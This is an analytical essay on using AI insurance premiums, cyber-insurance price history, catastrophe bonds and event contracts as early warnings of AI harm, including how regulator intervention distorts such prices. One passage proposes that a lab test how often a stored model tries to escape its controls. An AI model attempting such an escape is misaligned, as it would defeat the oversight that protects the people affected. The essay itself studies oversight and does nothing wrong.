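Anthropic can afford to go without much insurance. It has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), enough for 87 settlements the size of its copyright settlement. This helps people with claims against the company, but it weakens the proposal to use premiums as warnings, because a developer that bears its own losses doesn't ask an insurer to price them.

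### Why insurers are pulling back

Insurers can survive many separate losses, but not one that hits most of their customers at once. Thousands of businesses now depend on the same few models. Stocktwits' *OpenAI, Anthropic Plan To Use Investor Funds To Settle Multibillion-Dollar Lawsuits* quotes Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, as saying that insurers can't afford a provider's mistake that turns into "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". According to AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure*, Aon has given $400 million as an example of a single loss that insurers could absorb. Claims in Gen Re's example of the poisoned coding assistant could reach $8 billion.

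On this view the exclusions are rational. Lam argues that they may also keep insurance available, because underwriters who can't accept the AI risk might otherwise refuse to sell the policy.

Fear of correlated losses doesn't fully explain the wording. An insurer could limit such losses by capping what it pays for any one shared failure, as in Gen Re's example, and PYMNTS reports that some insurers are moving to cap AI losses in cyber policies. A blanket exclusion also removes cover for the claim of the injured customer at the hardware shop, whose accident is unrelated to anyone else's. Insurers may have chosen the exclusion because ISO's form was ready to use and a cap would take more work.

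Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, is more critical. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), he wants policy to create an insurance market that speeds up adoption instead. The concern that a lack of cover will slow adoption is plausible for a hospital whose board won't approve an uninsured system, or a supplier whose contracts require cover.

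There is less evidence that a lack of insurance is slowing AI use across the whole economy. The Big "I" cites a Bain & Company report that 95% of US companies use generative AI. That figure is from before the ISO forms took effect, so it doesn't show that the forms are harmless. But if Kessler is right that businesses are slow to buy AI cover even when insurers offer it, lack of insurance probably isn't what holds most of them back.

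John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that insurers had so far seen very limited claims. His colleague Nick Studer said that AI is often a new version of an old risk and can't be separated from the other causes of a loss. Suppose a hospital's records system fails after a programmer approves faulty code that an AI assistant wrote, and a technician then ignores the alarm. An insurer with a broad exclusion could blame the AI, while the hospital blames the technician. EconoFact makes a similar point about cyberattacks, where nobody may be able to prove whether the attacker used AI.

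Marsh has an interest here, since it earns money by arranging policies and its clients want broad ones. Its objection is still strong because it doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. The small number of claims so far is weaker evidence that insurers are overreacting. If insurers mainly fear one huge correlated loss, they should expect few claims until it happens.

Whoever is right, insurers could have filed the same exclusions in 2026 without AI having become any more dangerous that year.

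### What an official could read from this market today

| Kind of harm | Cover available | What is public | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent losses | Standalone AI policies, and ordinary policies without exclusions | Descriptions of the cover and very broad price ranges | What insurers expect to go wrong, but not yet whether it is happening more often |
| Rare large incidents | Umbrella, cyber and standalone policies, with reported standalone limits up to $50 million | Filed exclusions, and filed rates that include AI without a separate charge | Which losses insurers want to avoid |
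| Catastrophe | Perhaps a few hundred million dollars for a frontier developer | Share-offering documents and press reports | That insurers could pay for only a small part of it |

Small losses are the most promising for early warning because insurers could eventually see enough of them to notice a trend. But Cowbell's policy goes on sale only in January 2027. Even if claims came in quickly, Cowbell would probably have the claims data well before its prices reflected it, and the official would see neither the data nor the prices unless Cowbell published them. She would also have little access to Testudo's and Armilla's prices, because cover sold through Lloyd's generally falls outside the rate filings that states require.

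The regulated market could produce a public price for AI harm as a side effect. The ISO forms are optional, so an insurer might charge $10,000 for a general liability policy and $9,800 for the same policy with the generative AI exclusion, CG 40 47, attached. If it filed both rates, the $200 difference would be a public price for generative AI risk, and a rise to $400 would be worth investigating. If the insurer attached the exclusion and still charged $10,000, the filing would suggest that the risk was priced at zero.

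## What cyber-insurance prices showed, and when

AI insurance premiums have almost no history, but insurers have sold cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, data breaches and computer failures, for more than 20 years. Cyber insurance is the best available test of whether premiums track a new risk and rise early enough to warn anyone, and it mostly failed. Premiums rose steeply during a surge in ransomware, but only after the FBI had publicly warned about the attacks, and they were falling when claims began to climb again in 2024.

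### Attacks and prices since 2017

In June 2017, Russian operators released NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world through Windows computers without the latest security updates. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. Cyber-insurance premiums nevertheless held fairly steady in 2017 and 2018, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Cyber Insurance* (2021).

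Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, had a much larger effect. In October 2019 the FBI warned that ransomware attacks on businesses were becoming more targeted and costly. Premiums rose markedly in 2020, and in one survey more than half of brokers said their clients' prices had risen 10% to 30% between the third and fourth quarters. The steepest increases came a year later. Marsh's *Global Insurance Market Index Q1 2022* (2022) shows US prices up 130% in the last quarter of 2021 and 110% in the first quarter of 2022.

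Insurers were largely reacting to claims they had already received. Dyson (2022) reports that London insurers raised prices sharply at the end of 2021, partly because ransomware claims had pushed some loss ratios above 100%, meaning claims exceeded premiums. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projects a loss ratio of 129% for cyber policies that Lloyd's insurers sold in 2019, against 37% for those sold in 2015. To reach a 60% loss ratio on the 2019 policies, the insurers would have had to charge more than twice what they did.

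| Turning point | What prices did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Held steady through 2018 | No visible response for 18 months |
| Ransomware surge and FBI warning, 2019 | Rose markedly in 2020, then more than doubled in the US | Began 3 to 12 months after the warning; rose fastest 26 months after it |
| Fewer ransomware attacks, 2022 | Rose more slowly, then began to fall | Roughly coincided |
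| Rising claims, 2024 | Kept falling | Moved the wrong way until about mid-2026 in the US |
| Surge in AI-assisted attacks, October 2026 | May rise in the US in the second half of 2027, on one forecast | Would follow by 9 to 14 months |

When prices began to fall depends on the index. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, cites the broker Howden, which puts the worldwide peak in mid-2022. The American Academy of Actuaries puts the first year-on-year fall in the last quarter of 2022. Marsh's global index kept rising until mid-2023. The rating agency AM Best reports US price cuts only from the second quarter of 2024. These indices cover different customers and countries, so they could all be right. But in early 2023 an official could have seen prices rising or falling, depending on the index.

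Cyber-insurance prices failed worst as a warning in 2024. Insurers based in the US received almost 40% more cyber claims that year, while total US cyber premiums fell for the first time, by 7%. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, yet US prices dropped by an average of 5% in the last quarter. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the US loss ratio reached 53% in 2025, its second yearly rise, and that prices were still falling in early 2026.

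Christopher Graham, an analyst at AM Best, told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge led to an immediate increase in prices, whereas losses are now rising while prices fall. "Immediate" is fair if measured from when the claims reached insurers' accounts, but even then prices rose with the losses rather than before them.

In 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than a month. Dyson (2026) notes that such attacks failed to raise insurance prices partly because some victims had little or no insurance, which meant insurers paid little of the cost. An official who used that year's prices to judge total harm would have badly underestimated it.

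### Why prices rose too far and then fell

Insurance prices tend to move in an **underwriting cycle**, a swing between scarce, expensive cover and plentiful, cheap cover. After heavy losses, some insurers withdraw and the rest charge more. Higher prices bring profits, which attract new insurers and capital. Competition then pushes prices down until premiums no longer cover losses, and the cycle starts again.

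Multiplying US cyber premiums by AM Best's loss ratios gives a rough idea of how far prices diverged from claims. *US Cyber-Insurance Market Saw Dramatic Premium Growth in 2022* reports the ratios for 2021 and 2022.

| Year | Premiums of US-based insurers | Loss ratio | Claims, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $4.8 billion | 66% | $3.2 billion |
| 2022 | $7.3 billion | About 45% | $3.3 billion |
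| 2024 | $7.1 billion | 49% | $3.5 billion |
| 2025 | $7.5 billion | 53% | $4.0 billion |

Total cyber-insurance premiums rose by half in 2022, while claims barely changed. The number of policies grew by only 4%, so most of the increase was in the average premium. Insurers were restoring their profits after two bad years. An official who assumed a constant loss ratio would have thought the danger had grown by about half, even though ransomware attacks were decreasing that year.

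Part of the apparent growth in 2025 came from one insurer moving a block of business from an offshore company to a US one, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026). Without that move, premiums would have been roughly flat and claims would have risen less.

No published figures show exactly how much of the price changes came from risk, security or capital. Growing risk clearly started the increase in 2020, but by 2022 most of the rise looks like insurers returning to profit. Competition seems to have been the main cause of the later fall. New insurers were already entering the US market by mid-2022, according to *Global Insurance Price Increases Continued To Slow in Second Quarter*. By 2025 worldwide prices were 22% below their peak, while claims and expenses had averaged about 70% of premiums. An insurer that spends $70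 of every $100 in premiums on claims and expenses can cut the price to $78 and still make money, even if its customers are no safer.

Better security probably also helped. S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* credits faster detection of attacks, insurers' security requirements and customers' own security spending with keeping insurers profitable as prices fell. There were more claims, but at least some of them cost less. The average ransom paid by US clients of the broker Aon fell by 77% in 2024.

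Changes in cover make the price series harder to interpret. During the ransomware surge, insurers cut policy limits for hospitals, schools and public bodies, and many added lower limits for ransomware. A hospital that paid the same premium for half the limit was in effect paying double the price. In 2026, by contrast, insurers were offering broader cover at lower prices, so the effective price cut was larger than the fall in premiums suggested.

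These prices also draw on few independent opinions. In 2022 insurers passed 50% to 65% of worldwide cyber premiums to reinsurers, and the five largest reinsurers held about 62% of the cyber reinsurance market. Many insurers' price increases, like their exclusions, could therefore reflect one reinsurer's decision.

### How insurers set the early prices

Early cyber premiums involved a lot of guesswork. Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones (2019), in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, studied the policies, questionnaires and rate schedules that insurers had filed with US states. Insurers typically set base prices by a customer's revenue or assets, then adjusted them for its industry and only sometimes for its security. Some insurers wrote that they had little loss data and had looked to competitors' prices or to other kinds of insurance, so several insurers could charge similar prices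 because they had relied on the same guess.

The problem continued into the ransomware surge. The Record's *After a sharp rise, cyber insurance rates show signs of stabilizing* quotes Meredith Schnur of Marsh, who said insurers had imposed triple-digit increases "across the board, regardless of loss history". Careful and careless customers alike might have seen their prices double. An official could learn from these increases that insurers were worried about ransomware, which she already knew, but not which businesses were in danger. Insurers did not go back to pricing customers individually until 2022.

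### Whether insurance improved security

Supporters of cyber insurance hoped that insurers would do some of a regulator's work by inspecting companies' defences, charging less for good ones and using claims records to find out which defences prevented attacks. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, found that competition limited this. An insurer that demanded strict security could lose customers to one with an easy questionnaire. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021), in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, also concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

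Insurers had more power once cover became scarce. After 2020, many refused to insure companies that let staff log in remotely with only a password. By mid-2022, according to Marsh, companies without basic protections could expect higher prices and restricted cover, while prices for well-protected companies might steady. This pressure from insurers probably prevented some attacks. The number is hard to estimate because ransomware attacks also fell in 2022 for other reasons, probably including Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which disrupted criminal gangs.

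There is less evidence that insurers produced shared data. GAO found in 2021 that nobody had a comprehensive, central source of information on cyber incidents, and that most attacks went unreported or undetected. Some people in the industry wanted governments to help collect the data. An official who watched premiums to learn about the risk would therefore have been relying on insurers who hoped to learn about it from public agencies.

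### NotPetya, silent cover and war

Cyber premiums may have stayed flat after NotPetya partly because many of the losses fell under other policies. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under "all risks" property policies. This was silent cover, because the insurers had not set out to insure a worldwide cyberattack and their property premiums included no visible charge for one.

Merck's insurers refused to pay, arguing that a Russian attack fell under the policies' exclusion for hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack. The food company Mondelez and its insurer Zurich settled a similar dispute over a claim of about $100 million in 2022.

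Insurers gradually removed the silent cover. In 2019 Lloyd's of London told its insurers to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses, beginning with property policies in January 2020. American insurers also added cyber exclusions to their traditional policies. These changes moved risk from property policies to cyber policies at about the time cyber prices were rising, so some of the increase may reflect risks that property insurers had previously covered without charging for them.

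The problem may be coming back. Moody's has warned that silent cyber risk is creeping into property and casualty policies that are not priced for it (Recamara, 2026, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*).

Since the end of March 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks. A growing danger of another NotPetya might now raise these policies' prices only slightly, because insurers would expect to avoid paying for much of the damage. The rule took effect almost six years after NotPetya, so exclusions were an even slower signal than prices.

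### Catastrophe bonds

Cyber catastrophe bonds resemble event contracts more closely than ordinary insurance premiums do. Investors put up money that an insurer can keep if a specified disaster happens. Otherwise, they get their money back with interest well above the risk-free rate. Investors can also resell the bonds, so the price can change at any time, not just when a policy comes up for renewal.

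Suppose a one-year bond pays 10 percentage points more than a safe bond, but investors lose everything if a major cloud service fails for longer than a set time, which they think has a 2% chance of happening. If their estimate rises to 5% and they are no more cautious than before, the bond's price should fall by about three cents on the dollar. An official could learn much the same from that fall as from an event contract's price rising from 2 cents to 5 cents. The 10 points themselves are harder to interpret because they include a large reward for taking the risk. An official who read them as a 10% probability would overstate investors' original estimate fivefold.

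The market for cyber catastrophe bonds is tiny. The first appeared in 2023, and by July 2026 they made up 1.3% of all outstanding catastrophe bonds and similar securities. Only one new deal had closed that year, a $35 million issue that protects the reinsurer Hannover Re against major cloud outages. AXIS and Swiss Re did not renew theirs. Few of these bonds are traded, so the available prices are often brokers' quotes rather than prices from actual trades, and three years is far too short to test those prices against rare disasters.

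S&P Global Ratings attributes the lack of new bonds mainly to cheap ordinary reinsurance. This is a problem for a warning system because the market shrinks when insurers are least worried about the risk, so a regulator would have the fewest bond prices when complacency was most likely.

### How insurers responded to AI attacks in 2026

In 2026 AI systems became good enough at attacking networks to worry insurers. According to Dyson, insurers became wary because Anthropic launched Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. Tom Draper of the cyber insurer Coalition said insurers needed to scan their customers' systems with tools as advanced as the attackers'. David Warr of the insurer QBE expected any price increases to vary by industry.

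These worries had little effect on prices. Marsh's UK clients paid 7% less on average in the first quarter, and those with revenues between £1 billion and £5 billion paid 19% less. Insurers regarded claims as manageable and wanted new customers. Christopher Burgess of the insurer Markel said AI had so far mostly led to more convincing phishing emails and deepfakes, but not yet to the mass exploitation of vulnerabilities that people feared.

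Intelligence agencies responded to AI cyber risk sooner than the insurance market did. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI cyberattacks were months away (Insurance Business, *Spy chiefs say AI cyberattacks are months away*, 2026). In early October Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, was saying that AI had raised cyber risk tenfold. His warnings had not yet affected cyber-insurance prices, according to Sellers' *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (2026).

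*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports that the attacks then surged. Most of the 16 cybersecurity, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported dramatic increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise between 30% and 100%. On October 29, the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first half of the year. The same day, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

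Prices gave at most a very faint warning of the surge. Hemenway (2026), in *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 5% in Q3; Signs of Stabilization*, reports that worldwide cyber prices fell by another 4% between July and September, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row. US prices were flat, which ended a run of declines just before the surge. This change may not have been a signal, because US price cuts had been shrinking since at least the start of the year, and S&P Global Ratings attributes the slowdown to thinner profit margins after more than two years of cuts. An end to falling prices is also a weak reason to raise an alarm.

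Underwriters may have changed their questions before their prices. Marsh found that underwriters were already looking more closely at AI-related cyber risks in the third quarter. Some insurers also responded through policy wording. In *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, Phillips (2026) counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed AI exclusions, though not all use them. Phillips also criticises other insurers for not mentioning AI in their cyber wording at all.

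Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Schnur attributed a significant number of them to AI. Two fortnights are a small sample, and Marsh may have gained clients between them. Still, the count more than doubled in five months, before prices rose.

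In November, Coalition warned that AI attacks could raise claims and premiums (Underhill 2026, *Coalition*). S&P forecasts that US prices may start to rise in the second half of 2027, while European prices remain under pressure (Rosanes 2026, *US cyber rates plateau after 13 quarters of decline*). If S&P is right, US prices will start rising at least a year after the Five Eyes warning.

### What public authorities did with the prices

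No public agency is known to have issued a security warning or tightened a security rule because cyber premiums rose. Officials studied premiums for other reasons. Congress asked GAO to examine the cyber insurance market after some members questioned whether cover was available, affordable and stable. A later post, GAO's *Rising Cyberthreats Increase Cyber Insurance Premiums While Reducing Availability* (2022), treated higher prices as a problem for businesses that needed cover.

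State insurance regulators mostly wanted to know whether insurers could pay claims. Since 2015 they have required insurers to report cyber premiums, claims and losses, but only once a year. An official who relied on those reports would have learned in 2021 that premiums had risen in 2020. By then, ransomware was already front-page news.

An official who used cyber-insurance prices as an early warning would have gained little. The FBI warned about ransomware before prices rose, and intelligence agencies warned about AI-assisted attacks. Nobody seems to have tried using prices this way, so the lack of examples doesn't prove that they were useless.

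### How far the comparison applies to AI

Cyber insurance and AI insurance have some of the same weaknesses. Neither began with much loss data. A single fault can hit thousands of customers at once, as the CrowdStrike outage did, and businesses depend on a few suppliers of cloud services or AI models. Many of the same insurers and reinsurers will also set the premiums for AI insurance. Those premiums will therefore probably include a large charge for uncertainty and swing with the supply of capital.

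In other ways, AI premiums may be slower than cyber premiums to reflect harm. A company hit by ransomware knows within hours and has good reason to call its insurer. Much of the harm from AI falls on third parties, who may take years to sue. Cyber insurers already have this problem with lawsuits against their customers. AM Best reports that these third-party claims are trending up 30% and usually take longer to resolve, which makes future losses harder to predict.

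The cause of an AI loss is also easier to dispute. A ransom note leaves little doubt that an attack took place, but an insurer may spend years finding out whether it has to pay for a mistake that involved both people and software.

AI systems also change faster than insurers reprice. A developer can replace the model behind thousands of products in a day, but most customers' premiums stay fixed for a year. An insurer that bases its prices on past claims may be pricing the risk of models that are no longer in use.

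AI premiums could be better early warnings than cyber premiums because thousands of businesses may use the same AI model. An insurer that tests the model once learns something about all of them, whereas a cyber-insurer has to assess each company's network separately because every network is different. If the model test finds a serious fault, the insurer could raise its quotes before any customer makes a claim.

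An insurance price that reacts slowly can also be more useful where regulators have little other information. Ransomware victims often complained to the FBI, but nobody has to report most chatbot errors or deleted databases. If premiums for insurance against everyday AI losses rose a year after those losses became more common, regulators might still learn of the trend sooner than they otherwise would. But a year's delay would make premiums useless as a warning of an AI-enabled attack on a power grid.

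## What happens when regulators act on a price

*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) distinguishes forecasts that don't affect the outcome, such as weather forecasts, from forecasts that can change it, such as sales forecasts. Managers who see a low sales forecast, for example, may offer discounts to raise sales. The price of an event contract can also change the outcome once a regulator acts on it. If the regulator prevents the incident, traders who bet that it would happen lose their money even though their warning was correct, and they will take this into account before they trade.

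Suppose everybody knows that a serious AI incident has a 30% chance of happening this quarter if the regulator does nothing, and a 5% chance if it intervenes. The regulator intervenes whenever the contract's price exceeds 20 cents. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the regulator intervenes, so the contract is worth only 5 cents. But if the price then falls to 5 cents, the regulator does nothing, and the contract is worth 30 cents. No steady price is right, because the contract is worth 5 cents at every price above 20 cents and 30 cents at every price up to 20.

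The price might stall just below the threshold at which the official acts. A trader who knows the danger is 30% will buy at 15 cents, but if her purchases push the price to 21 cents, the official will step in and her contracts will be worth only 5 cents. So she stops buying at 20 cents, and the official does nothing about the danger.

Lowering the threshold moves the problem to smaller dangers. Suppose intervention always cuts the danger to a sixth and the threshold is 4 cents. The 30% danger now has a steady price, because 5 cents brings intervention and 5 cents is then correct. But a 10% danger has none. In general, if intervention multiplies the danger by *f* and the threshold is *t*, no steady price exists for dangers between

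*t* and *t* / *f*

With a threshold of 4 cents, that means dangers between 4% and 24%.

Successful intervention also makes the contract look inaccurate. If traders did not expect the regulator to act and the price stayed at 30 cents, about 5 incidents would occur in 100 such quarters instead of 30. Anyone checking the contract's calibration would conclude that its prices had been six times too high.

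### When a price can still reveal the danger

The paradox is weaker if the regulator's response grows smoothly with the danger. *Self-Destroying Prophecies* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) gives the example of a bank supervisor who always acts to halve a bank's chance of failing. If the bank would otherwise have a 6% chance of failure, investors expect 3% and demand about 3 percentage points of extra interest on its debt. That extra interest reflects the danger after intervention, but the supervisor can double it to recover the original 6%.

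This method fails if the supervisor always reduces the danger to the same level. Under a zero-tolerance policy, investors would treat every threatened bank as safe, so a 6% danger would produce the same price as a 60% danger. Birchler and Facchinetti also doubt that supervisors respond smoothly in practice. Supervisors dislike intervening in public, so they tend to wait and then take a large step, which brings the paradox back for some levels of danger.

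Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009), in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, worked out what happens when the supervisor either intervenes or doesn't. Their argument is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. Traders know what a bank is worth. The supervisor doesn't, and wants to help only banks worth less than 50. Her help adds 20 to a bank's value.
2. If she follows this policy, a bank worth 40 trades at 60, because traders count on the help. A bank worth 60 gets no help and also trades at 60.
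3. A price of 60 therefore tells her that the bank is worth either 40 or 60. Her own information has to settle which.
4. If her examiners' estimates are never wrong by more than 8, they will put the weaker bank at 48 or less and the stronger one at 52 or more. She can always tell them apart.
5. If the estimates can be wrong by 15, an estimate of 50 fits both banks, and she can't reliably help one without also helping the other.

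The largest possible error in the supervisor's information has to be less than half of what her help adds, which here means less than 10. Close to that limit, traders and the supervisor can also settle into a pattern in which she intervenes too often if she watches share prices, or too seldom if she watches debt prices. If her information is worse than the limit allows, no set of prices is consistent with her policy, which Bond and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of trading.

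The same reasoning applies to the contract on an AI incident. A price of 5 cents could mean a 30% danger that the regulator is about to reduce or a 5% danger that it will ignore. These dangers differ by 25 percentage points, so the official can tell which one the price reflects if her own estimate is never wrong by more than about 12 points. Few agencies could promise that accuracy for a new frontier model. This is the most serious problem for the proposal, because supporters want prices to help where regulators know little, but under the theory regulators can interpret those prices only if they already know a fair amount.

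The ambiguity disappears when the danger and the intervention both move a price in the same direction. If a supervisor sells off a weak bank's assets cheaply, the bank's shares lose even more value, so a lower price always means a weaker bank. An AI developer's shares might behave this way, since a dangerous fault and an order to withdraw the model would both lower their price. But a competitor's better model would also lower it, so a fall wouldn't necessarily indicate danger.

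### Whether traders would still look for problems

Even when a regulator can interpret a price, relying on it may make it less informative. Bond and Goldstein (2011), in *Government intervention and information aggregation by prices*, modelled risk-averse traders. When a government uses its own information to help weak firms, it reduces the losses that traders fear, so they bet more on what they know. If it follows the market price instead, they lose that protection and bet less. In the model, the government does best by committing in advance to use the price less than it will want to after seeing it. Bond and Goldstein suggest that an official who is overconfident about her own information might naturally give the price less weight.

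Siemroth (2018), in *The informational content of prices when policy makers react to financial markets*, finds that random trading can sometimes help policy makers learn from prices. If part of every price movement is noise, informed traders can profit without revealing everything they know, so they keep trading. Siemroth also finds that using prices to guide policy works better when the policy has a smaller effect on the asset's value.

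These models differ on how open the regulator should be. In Bond and Goldstein's model, publishing what the government knows about the danger discourages traders, because it removes their advantage, while publishing its goals encourages them. Siemroth finds that a regulator whose actions have large effects should usually publish its information too, because traders otherwise fear a surprise. An AI regulator should probably explain how it would respond to different dangers, but whether it should publish its inspectors' findings before trading is less clear.

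Traders may also start studying the regulator instead of the AI system. In Brunnermeier, Sockin and Xiong's model of Chinese financial markets, government intervention can lead investors to ignore economic fundamentals entirely and focus on the government's next move. An analyst might earn more by learning when the AI agency's committee meets than by testing a chatbot.

A regulator that acts on a price can make a random movement look meaningful. Texas McCombs' *When Learning From Prices Leads to Mistakes* describes this problem in several kinds of market. If a careless trade raises an event contract's price and the regulator then announces an inspection, other traders may take the inspection as evidence that something is wrong and push the price higher.

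### What bank supervisors learned from market prices

Bank supervisors have considered market warnings for decades. Many proposals concern subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after its depositors and most other creditors. Holders of this debt have good reason to worry about the bank, so they should demand a higher yield when it weakens. In 2001 Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, said that a large change in yields could prompt closer monitoring. Others wanted yields to trigger intervention directly. *Self-Destroying Prophecies* quotes a Swiss supervisor who said "I do not need a spring gun," apparently rejecting an automatic trigger of this kind.

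Several studies tested whether prices improved on what supervisors already knew. Berger, Davies and Flannery (2000) found that share and bond markets generally predicted the later performance of large US banking companies better than supervisors' assessments did, although supervisors may have done better soon after an inspection. Krainer and Lopez (2004) found that share prices predicted changes in supervisors' ratings up to a year ahead, but adding them to a model that already used supervisory data improved its forecasts only slightly. In Europe, Gropp, Vesala and Vulpes found that a measure based on share prices gave 6 to 18 months' warning of trouble, while subordinated-debt yields gave a useful signal only shortly before it.

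These results are encouraging, but Birchler and Facchinetti point out that they come from a period when supervisors probably reacted little to prices. Debt prices behaved differently when investors expected supervisors to act. DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (2001) found that when examiners gave a troubled bank an unexpectedly bad rating, its debt often rose in price, apparently because investors cared more about the coming intervention than about the bad news. A supervisor who watched only the price would have thought the bank had become healthier.

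Market prices gave little warning of the risks that built up before the 2008 financial crisis. Credit default swaps pay out if a borrower defaults, so their price should rise with the risk of default. In early 2007, swaps on large banks were close to their cheapest ever, although the banks had already made many of the loans and investments that would ruin them. Min (2015), in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline*, notes that market discipline did not prevent this build-up, and that policymakers still came to rely on it more afterwards.

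Default swaps did better once trouble had begun. Their prices rose from the summer of 2007, months before the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008 and the failure of Lehman Brothers that September. After the Bear Stearns rescue, protection against a Lehman default became much cheaper because investors had seen that the government might step in, not because Lehman's loans had improved.

Silicon Valley Bank's shares gave a confusing signal before the bank failed in 2023. They lost about two-thirds of their value in 2022, then rose about 16% between the new year and March 8. They fell 60% the next day, and regulators closed the bank on March 10. The Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Another warning might not have helped much, because the supervisors' main failure was acting too slowly on what they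 already knew.

Default swaps gave more notice at Credit Suisse, where their prices jumped in October 2022, more than five months before UBS agreed to take the bank over. But the jump also added to rumours about the bank, and customers withdrew more than 100 billion francs that quarter. A high price on an AI incident should do less damage by itself, because expecting an AI system to fail generally can't cause the failure, as it can with a bank.

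Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed in 2009 to make the response to default swap prices largely automatic. If the price of protection on a large bank's debt stayed above a set level, the bank would have to raise capital until the price came down. If it failed to do so in time, the regulator would run a stress test and take over the bank only if the test showed that its debt was at risk. Because the plan avoids bailouts, creditors could still lose money after the regulator stepped in, so the price would still reflect some of the danger.

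The automatic rule addresses supervisors' reluctance to act, which was the problem at Silicon Valley Bank. But it would probably have done little for that bank, because few investors traded default swaps on banks of its size. Contracts on AI harm would also have few traders.

### Contracts that allow for intervention

An exchange could try to avoid the paradox by cancelling the contract and refunding everyone if the regulator intervenes. The price would then estimate the chance of an incident without intervention, which is what the official wants to know. In the opening example, 30 cents would be the right price.

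Refunds create a new problem if the regulator always intervenes above 20 cents. Every contract that reaches 21 cents ends in a refund, so nobody profits from finding the danger. To keep the contract worth trading, the regulator would sometimes have to not intervene. Suppose it ignores one alarm in ten at random. The price can then settle at 30 cents, but one time in ten the danger stays at 30% instead of falling to 5%, which adds an average of 2.5 percentage points to the chance of an incident after each alarm. That might be acceptable for a contract on chatbot refunds, but no official could defend it for one on an attack on a power grid.

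Letting the official choose which alarms to ignore is worse than drawing lots. Suppose half of all models that cause alarm have a hidden fault and a 55% chance of an incident, while the rest have a 5% chance. If inspectors find every fault and the official intervenes each time, the only contracts left in force are those on sound models. Traders who understand this will pay 5 cents, and the official will see a reassuring price even though the average chance of an incident across all these models is 30%.

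The exchange would also need a clear definition of intervention. A private telephone call that persuades a developer to delay a model may reduce the danger just as much as an order to withdraw it, but the call is harder to recognise.

Birchler and Facchinetti suggest changing the payout instead of cancelling the contract. A contract that pays $1 if the quarter passes without an incident might be worth 70 cents without intervention and 95 cents with it. If the exchange paid only about 74 cents after an intervention, the contract would be worth 70 cents either way, because 95% of 74 cents is about 70 cents. The official could then read the 30% danger directly from the price. But the right payout depends on the danger and on how much the intervention reduces it. If she overestimates that reduction, the payout will be too low and she will overestimate the danger.

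Another possibility is to add a contract that pays if the regulator intervenes. Suppose the incident contract costs 5 cents. If the intervention contract costs nearly $1, the official can infer that traders see a large danger and expect her to reduce it. If it costs almost nothing, she can infer that they see only a small danger. In the theory of Bond and colleagues, this solves the problem even if her own information is poor.

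Acting on a price worked less well with real people. *An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital Triggering Mechanisms* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2011) recruited 424 students. Some traded an asset while others acted as regulators. Intervention added $2 to the asset's value, and regulators earned money for intervening only when the original value was below $5. The regulators made mistakes in almost 25% of the periods in which the price should, in theory, have been ambiguous. An automatic trigger produced mistakes in 38% of its own ambiguous periods.

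With a contract on intervention added, regulators made mistakes in 12% of all periods, including those where the decision was easy, which was no clear improvement overall. The contract helped least when the asset was worth slightly more than $5, which was when regulators most needed help. Its average price was then 52 cents on the dollar, so traders had little idea what the regulator would do. Each market had only ten traders. Larger markets might work better, but a contract on AI harm might not have many more traders.

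A more promising remedy is to trade contracts on quantities that the regulator's actions do not affect. An independent laboratory could keep a copy of a new model and announce that next month it will test how often the model tries to escape its controls. An order to withdraw the model from sale would not change how the stored copy behaves, so traders could forecast the result without guessing what the regulator will do. The disadvantage is that the regulator learns about a test instead of about harm, and has to judge how closely the two are related.

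### Starting an inspection instead of a sanction

False alarms are less harmful when a price triggers an inspection instead of an order, but this doesn't entirely remove the paradox. An inspection that always finds the fault and leads to a repair reduces the danger as much as an order would.

Real inspections miss some faults, which makes the price easier to interpret. Suppose an inspection finds and fixes the fault half the time, reducing the average danger from 30% to 17.5%. If the threshold for inspection is 10 cents, a price of 17.5 cents triggers an inspection and matches the danger that remains. There is no stable price when the danger before inspection is between 10% and about 17%, a much narrower range than the 10% to 60% under the original, stronger intervention.

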